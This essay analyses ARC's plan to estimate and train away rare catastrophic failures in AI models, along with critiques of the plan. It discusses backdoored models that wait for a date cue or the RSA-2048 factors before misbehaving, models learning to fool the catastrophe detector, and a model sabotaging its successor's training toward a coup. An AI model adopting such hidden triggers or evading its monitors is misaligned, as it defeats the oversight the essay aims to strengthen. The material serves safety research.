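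If the detector never fires, the measured failure rate is zero and will almost certainly stay zero after a small change to the weights, so it provides no training signal.

A mechanistic estimate can still respond to such a change. In an example of Hilton's, three neurons each check a different sign of the date, and the structure of the network shows that it will misbehave if all three fire at once. An estimator can work this out without an input that makes them all fire. If it treats the neurons as independent and estimates their probabilities of firing as q₁, q₂ and q₃, training can lower

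ln(q₁q₂q₃) = ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ln q₃.

A change that makes the first neuron fire 10% less often lowers the natural logarithm of the product by about 0.105, whether the product is 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹⁸, so the signal is equally strong however rare the event is.

But making the neurons fire less often on D would leave the dangerous behaviour in the weights. Step 3 is supposed to deal with this by shifting D towards articles that set the neurons off. The estimate then rises again, and training has to lower it another way. The lasting solution is to cut the connection between the three neurons and the bad behaviour, which Hilton hopes will be fairly easy once the algorithm has found that connection.

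A person or a search process still has to come up with a suitable distribution. A member of Hilton's audience doubted that this was possible, since nobody could have predicted that humans would like ice cream. Hilton replied to a related question by saying that all adversarial training depends on thinking of plausible situations, and that his approach makes this easier because a distribution can leave the details open.

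A trigger from cryptography is harder to deal with. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. A model could plan to misbehave as soon as its input contains those primes, which it can check by multiplying them. A random number of the right length has roughly a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the two primes, so no ordinary distribution would give the trigger a meaningful probability.

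ARC acknowledges the problem and wants D to include distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". The failure would be certain on that distribution, so the estimator wouldn't need to detect a tiny probability. But it would have to make estimates about inputs that nobody can construct, and the search would have to find this condition among countless others. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, knew of no proposed solution.

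### Is it enough to match sampling?

If the detector fires with probability p, its mark has variance p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p for a rare event. With a budget of N runs, the matching sampling principle therefore allows a squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever

p² ≤ p/N, or p ≤ 1/N.

Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁹ and the number of samples N is 10⁶. The principle allows a squared error of 10⁻¹⁵, and always estimating zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller. An estimator can therefore satisfy the criterion without using any information about the network. Such an estimator would be useless for training because its estimate never changes.

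The criterion is equally tolerant of estimates that are too high. These are the estimates it allows when the true probability is one in a billion:

| Budget in runs | Estimates within the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0 to 33 in a billion |
| 10^8 | 0 to 4.2 in a billion |
| 10^10 | 0.68 to 1.32 in a billion |
| 10^12 | 0.97 to 1.03 in a billion |

The principle applies to every budget, so an estimator that always returns zero would eventually violate it. But it rules out zero only when N is greater than 1/p, and with that many runs sampling would probably have found the failure anyway. If an estimator only matches sampling, developers could get the same warnings from sampling with about the same computation. A safety case (an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) needs estimates that are much better than sampling on rare events.

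ARC's goals go further than matching sampling. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC also wants to answer questions that are intractable for sampling but should be straightforward for anyone who understood how the model works. He is especially interested in predicting how a model will behave when its inputs change. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to far outperform sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure. The whole safety case for rare failures depends on that expectation.

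A stricter criterion would be to match importance sampling. Suppose half of its draws are failing inputs, in their usual proportions. After the correction for this, each of them counts as 2p and every other draw as 0. The average is still p, but the variance is only p², so N draws have an expected squared error of

p² / N.

An estimate of zero now exceeds the error limit for any budget of more than one run, and a hundred runs give a typical error of 10% of p, however small p is. Building this ideal sampler would require already knowing p and how to find the failures. It is still a useful standard for a mechanistic estimator, and Hilton says that the strongest forms of ARC's conjecture would require doing better than any sampling method.

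One can also change how the error is measured. For their experiments on rare tokens, Hilton and Gabriel Wu used the Itakura–Saito loss, which suits very small probabilities better than squared error. For a true probability p and an estimate q it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 0 if the estimate is exact, about 1.4 if it is ten times too high, about 6.7 if it is ten times too low, and infinite if it is zero. A version of the matching principle that used this loss would be much closer to what safety requires, although ordinary sampling would also fail it whenever the sample contained no failures.

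### A detector that the model can fool

If M is cleverer than the detector, training could reward it for disguising catastrophic outputs. ARC's reply is to make C robust enough that M can fool it only by deliberately trying to, and to add mechanistic anomaly detection. If A(x) is 1 when C stays silent for an unusual reason and 0 otherwise, training would minimise

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}].

This counts an input as a failure if the detector fires or if it is suspicious that the detector doesn't fire. But nobody has yet defined A precisely.

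The detector C may not need to be very reliable, because a good estimator could measure even a small chance of detection. Suppose the model M does something catastrophic on one input in a billion and C recognises one such action in a million. C then fires with probability 10⁻¹⁵, which an accurate estimator would still distinguish from zero. However, training could lower this probability by making the catastrophe either rarer or harder to recognise, and the estimate would not show which had happened. A weak detector is therefore more useful for measuring a finished model than for training one.

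C can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly marks one harmless output in a million as catastrophic, the estimate can't fall much below 10⁻⁶, and a real failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would hardly affect it. Training might then mostly teach the model to avoid harmless outputs that C flags. Measuring a real failure rate of one in a billion would require C to raise false alarms even less often than that, or the estimator to separate false alarms from real failures.

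Some catastrophes are also hard to recognise from a single output. Winer includes indirect ones, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, which might then carry out a coup. To catch this, the detector would have to flag a small change to training code as dangerous.

### Small probabilities and larger errors

In a comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Hilton said one of the objections that worried him most was that small estimates could be "lost in the noise". An estimator that is off by one in a hundred thousand would be excellent for most purposes, but that error is ten thousand times larger than a probability of one in a billion.

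Estimating the probability as a product can avoid this, because a 10% error in one factor changes the result by 10%, however small the result is. But the estimate can still be badly wrong if it ignores a correlation between the factors. A model that is set to fail in 2032 may well check several signs of the date, and on the real date they will all be present. Suppose six signs each appear in one input in a million, always together. The true probability that all six are present is 10⁻⁶, but multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻³⁶. Each extra check lowers the estimate by a factor of a million without changing the true probability. The estimate has to account for the signs' common cause.

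Training a model to lower its estimated risk makes any remaining errors in the estimates worse. Suppose a developer compares a thousand equally dangerous versions of a model, using an estimator that is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The version with the lowest estimate will typically look about 25 times safer than it is. Gradient descent searches far more thoroughly for weights whose danger the estimator underestimates, which is why Winer says the estimator must be adversarially robust.

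The "train and explain" version of ARC's principle is part of an answer. According to this version, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that can keep the estimates accurate, and this should hold even for algorithms that train against those estimates. But the estimates only have to be as accurate as sampling, and for sufficiently rare failures an estimate of zero already meets that standard.

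Matolcsi doubts that low probability estimation can work at all for large models. His example is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a death threat. This could happen in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities.

ARC usually replies that the estimates only need to be as well informed as the model, not precise. That would be enough to catch a model that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity, since such a model has some estimate of how likely the opportunity is. But Matolcsi argues that extracting this probability is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and that following distributions through the network doesn't obviously help with it. His argument is weaker if the weights contain a rule that can be found without extracting that probability, as in Hilton's example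 of three neurons.

### Inputs that follow no formula

An accurate understanding of the model still doesn't determine how often it will fail, because that also depends on what people send it. Matolcsi imagines an explanation which shows that a model misbehaves if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, presuming independence gives a probability of

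(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. If one in a hundred of the extremely unkind prompts also has the other two properties, the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 250,000 times the estimate. A sample of ten thousand prompts would then have a 98% chance of containing no prompt with all three properties.

If an explanation only has to include information that the model's weights represent, it can leave out this connection when the weights don't represent it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for deliberate deception. For accidental misbehaviour, the explanation loses most of its practical value, because the weights usually don't represent how often people will provoke the misbehaviour.

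ARC's newer plan to learn facts about the inputs from data could help here. Once an explanation has identified the three properties, a developer could search a billion stored prompts for them without running either the model or the slow detector. The search would require a quick test for each property, but the properties that matter in a real network may have no names.

Training doesn't require the true frequency of failures, so D can be artificial as long as the estimate falls when the model becomes safer. Matolcsi finds this use more promising, and thinks even much simpler tools than ARC's might make it worthwhile. But he considers it very hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic. It would be harder still to foresee that a model might misbehave on such a distribution without being able to name an input that would cause this.

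A program that generates realistic inputs would formally define the input distribution D. But in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi objected that this only moves the problem to the program, which itself has to learn from real data.

Agents that browse the web or run code add another complication, because their later inputs depend on their earlier actions. Changing M therefore also changes the inputs it receives. When somebody at Hilton's talk objected that real threats would involve long interactions, Hilton agreed that the method must handle a model's own sampled outputs and its calls to other programs, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

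### The price of an explanation

Explaining a model alongside its training might double the computation. The Alignment Research Center calls this an alignment tax of 100%, meaning that making the model safe would take as much additional computation as training it. A company that fears losing to a competitor may object, but a factor of two isn't prohibitive when so much is at stake.

This figure covers only the search for the explanation. The scheme also needs an estimate every time it adjusts D or M, and each estimate covers the detector as well as the model. If C takes a thousand times as long to run as M, an estimate equivalent to ten runs of the combined system takes about as much compute as 10,000 runs of M. Developers could reduce this by estimating less often or by starting with a detector that needs less compute. If the principle's constant is large, though, the real tax could be far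 more than 100%. Nobody can measure it until a method works on trained networks.

### A mathematician's objections

A postdoctoral mathematician who was moving into AI safety reviewed ARC's programme in 2026. The reviewer considered the results on wide random networks solid mathematics and the open problems worth working on, but thought their contribution to safety was still only potential. The programme had no concrete proposal for estimating low probabilities on real inputs, detecting anomalies or defining what a model should aim at. The reviewer also couldn't see how it would produce a guarantee for a leading AI system within the few years that are probably left.

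The reviewer was also concerned that the same estimates could help companies train more capable models, because the estimates can replace ordinary training samples. This is possible in principle, but in the one published test, training on the estimates was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

The reviewer also argued that AI systems now write much of the data, so samples of it no longer show what people want. This matters most for choosing a target, which Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Winer also says ARC won't be able to test its ideas about choosing a target for years. The catastrophe scheme needs a less complete answer, since a detector only has to recognise disasters, not define good behaviour in general.

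ARC's researchers have answered similar doubts. Hilton thinks that if ARC can develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, it will probably be useful for something, just as an exhaustive understanding of networks would be. His case therefore doesn't depend on the full scheme. On this view, low probability estimation is a way to refine the plans, and ARC may revise it. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't show that it will prevent rare failures.

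Christiano defends the more ambitious goal as a backup. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. If they do, he expects that even successful efforts to delay dangerous systems would gain only months or years, and that immediate threats would overwhelm researchers during that time. He therefore wants to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.
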